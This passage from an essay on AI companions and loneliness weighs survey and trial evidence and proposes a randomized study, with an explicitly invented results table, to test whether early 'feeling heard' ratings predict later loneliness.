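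The two measures of loneliness may have given different results because social connection is more stable, as Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's article. The result for the single question may also be partly chance. The French trial makes an effect on loneliness more believable, since random assignment rules out a deteriorating marriage as the explanation for a difference between groups. But neither study tested whether the people who had felt most heard became more or less lonely than the rest.

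### Relief that doesn't need to last

A conversation can be worth having even if it changes nothing a month later, just as a headache tablet is useful even though it doesn't prevent next month's headache. Being less lonely for one evening makes that evening better. A rating taken straight after the conversation measures this benefit directly, so for this purpose it isn't a surrogate.

A single evening's conversation may matter a great deal to some people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped keep them from suicide. These are users' own accounts, and nobody knows what would have happened without the app, but a small average increase in loneliness would be a poor reason to dismiss them.

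People with few other contacts might also benefit where students do not, because a chatbot would replace less of their contact with other people. Dunn tells the Association for Psychological Science that chatbots are like potato chips, a reasonable choice for someone who is starving and has nothing better. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, which she calls an urgent question.

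Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Among those with small social networks, heavy use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using it. But the people who were doing worst may have turned to the chatbots most, so only a trial with isolated participants can settle whether chatbots help them.

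### A study that would test the link

A team could test whether an early rating predicts later loneliness by randomly assigning people to one of four partners for six months: a trained volunteer, a warm AI, an agreeable AI or a plain, businesslike AI. A fifth group would keep a journal, to show whether any partner is better than none. If 800 people in each group completed the study, and loneliness at the start and end correlated at 0.7, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness between two groups.

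Before the first conversation, the team would tell everyone with a partner that it may be a person or an AI. Afterwards, participants would rate how heard they felt, learn who had answered, and rate the same conversation again. They could then write as often as they liked or stop. After one, three and six months, everyone, including those who stopped, would answer questions about loneliness and time with other people. The team could check whether the blind or the informed rating better predicts those answers.

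The results might look like this invented example:

| Partner | Feeling heard after the first conversation (1–5) | Loneliness after six months (20–80) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable AI | 4.4 | 43 |
| Warm AI | 4.2 | 42 |
| Volunteer | 3.9 | 39 |
| Plain AI | 3.4 | 43 |

The team would first look within each group, adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. Suppose each extra point of feeling heard goes with 1 point less loneliness. The rating then passes the first test, although people who are easily pleased may both give higher ratings and be less lonely.

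Next, the team would compare the predicted differences between groups with the actual ones. Based on the ratings, people with the warm AI were predicted to be 0.8 points less lonely than those with the plain one, and they are 1 point less lonely. They were also predicted to be 0.3 points less lonely than people with a volunteer, but they are 3 points lonelier. The agreeable AI has the highest rating, but people with it are no less lonely than those with the plain one. In this example, a company could use first ratings to choose between a warm and a plain chatbot, but a health service could not use them to decide whether to replace its volunteers.

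Four partners allow only a few such comparisons, so other teams would need to repeat the study with different volunteers and models. Medical researchers likewise pool several trials to check a surrogate. A team could start with existing data, because Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both collected early ratings of the AI and later measures of participants' social lives. Reanalysing these data would show whether the people who felt most understood at the start were doing better a few weeks later, though only for people whose partner was an AI.
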